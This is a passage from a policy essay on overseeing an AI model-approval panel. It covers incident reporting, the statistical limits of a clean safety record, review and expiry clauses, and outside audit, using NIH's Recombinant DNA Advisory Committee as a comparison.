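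Incident counts can rise because reporting has improved. The number of serious adverse events known to NIH rose from 39 to 691 after it cracked down on late reporting, although the treatments had not suddenly become more dangerous. The panel should say who discovered each incident. If journalists or customers find most incidents before the developer reports them, the reporting system is failing, even if the total is low.

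A panel will also adapt to whatever critics watch most closely. If they complained only about its low refusal rate, it could raise it by refusing a few harmless models from small companies. It should publish the full list of cases so that others can calculate their own figures.

### Why a clean safety record says little at first

Suppose a panel has approved 20 models, and each has been in use for a year without a serious incident. Luck could produce this record even if incidents were fairly common, just as it could produce the 300 clean test runs in the invented review.

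Let *p* be the chance that an approved model causes a serious incident in its first year. The chance that one model does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the 20 does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 20 times. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So the data are compatible with a rate of almost 14 percent, or about one model in seven. (The limit does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower. It means that any higher rate would give a clean record less than one time in 20.)

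The limit falls slowly as clean cases accumulate. The last column assumes that the panel approves 15 models a year.

| Models without a serious incident | 95% upper limit on the rate | Years needed to approve that many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Less than 1 |
| 20 | 14% | 1.3 |
| 59 | 5% | 4 |
| 299 | 1% | 20 |

A clean record is also weak evidence that the panel made any difference, because there might have been no incidents without it. If each model had a 5 percent chance of causing a serious incident without review, 20 unreviewed models would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of causing none during the year.

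The calculation assumes that the models are independent, so that an incident in one doesn't make an incident in another more likely. This is often untrue of frontier models, because a developer may build several from the same base and protect them with the same safeguards. If the 20 models came from five families, and all the models in a family would fail together, the panel would have only five independent cases, and the upper limit would be 45 percent.

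It also assumes the models are alike. Suppose 18 of the 20 were too weak to do much harm and only two could have helped with a serious cyberattack. For models as capable as those two, the limit is 78 percent. The next model the panel reviews will probably be more capable still, and the old record may provide almost no evidence about it.

In the early years, an evaluator should look at evidence that accumulates faster than serious incidents do. Near misses are one source. An auditor can also plant weaknesses in a test model and see whether the panel's evaluators find them. If they find only 12 of 20, the panel learns of a gap in its testing within weeks and without anyone being harmed.

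### Review clauses and expiry dates

A review clause requires somebody to examine the panel by a fixed date and publish the findings. An expiry clause ends the panel's powers on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them, as Texas law does for the state's public insurance office. RAC had little legal protection. Its guidelines never became formal regulations, and NIH treated it as a committee it could keep or drop, so officials were able to end its reviews by publishing a notice. A statute does not guarantee a panel's survival, since Britain's Health and Safety Commission had one and still disappeared in a merger.

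An expiry clause makes legislators pay attention to a panel they might otherwise forget, and it gives developers some assurance that a burdensome review won't outlive its purpose. But it also lets opponents end the panel by blocking a vote to renew it. The American programme that made high-risk chemical plants guard against terrorism lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not act in time, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. A few wealthy developers could probably delay a panel's renewal in the same way.

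For an AI panel, a review every two years seems safer than a hard expiry date. The interval is short because a threshold based on computing power can go out of date that quickly. If legislators insist on an expiry date, the law could extend the panel's powers for another year whenever they miss the deadline. They could also let the threshold expire instead of the panel, which would make them update the part most likely to be wrong.

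The law should say in advance what would justify closing the panel or narrowing its work. The Institute of Medicine's test for RAC is a reasonable starting point. Under that test, a trial would get public review only if other bodies could not assess it adequately and it met one of three conditions: it used a method nobody had tried in people, its safety data came from a new kind of test of unproven value, or its possible harms were not widely known. An AI version would keep full review for models that have a new dangerous ability, rely on an untried test for their safety case, or fail in ways that other regulators don't yet understand.

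Most frontier models would meet at least one of these conditions today. If fewer did in future, the panel could leave models that met none of them to its staff. Neither the agency nor the panel should have sole control over which cases the panel reviews, because the agency may want less work and the panel may want to preserve its role. Before 2016, recommendations from at least three RAC members could lead to a public review, although in practice NIH had come to expect five. An AI panel could let any two public members require a review of a model that the agency had exempted.

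### Outside audit of the panel

The reviewer should be independent of the panel, the agency and the developers. In the United States, Congress's audit office could do the review, since it already examines the FDA's committees. Its reviewers would need security clearance and access to closed files, and the office should choose the sample of cases itself.

The RAND Corporation's comparison of seven American security regimes suggests four things an auditor should check: capable leadership with enough resources, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care get firms to adopt common security standards, and finds that a regime needs all four. When one was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more frequent.

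They also identified two principles for designing such a regime. Its demands should be proportionate to a firm's risk and capacity, and it should be open and involve the people it affects. The comparison covers protecting systems and data, not deciding whether to release a product, and case studies can't show how much each element contributes. The comparison is still a better checklist than the panel's own annual report, which will tend to emphasize what the panel does well.

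The RAC would have had mixed results on such an audit in the 1990s. Its requirements were detailed and public, and NIH could enforce them by withholding money, as it did after a researcher ran an early experiment in Italy and Israel to avoid the committee. Verification was weak because NIH relied on researchers to report their own problems. An auditor who compared the FDA's files with NIH's in 1995 might have found the missing reports before NIH decided to stop requiring the committee's approval.
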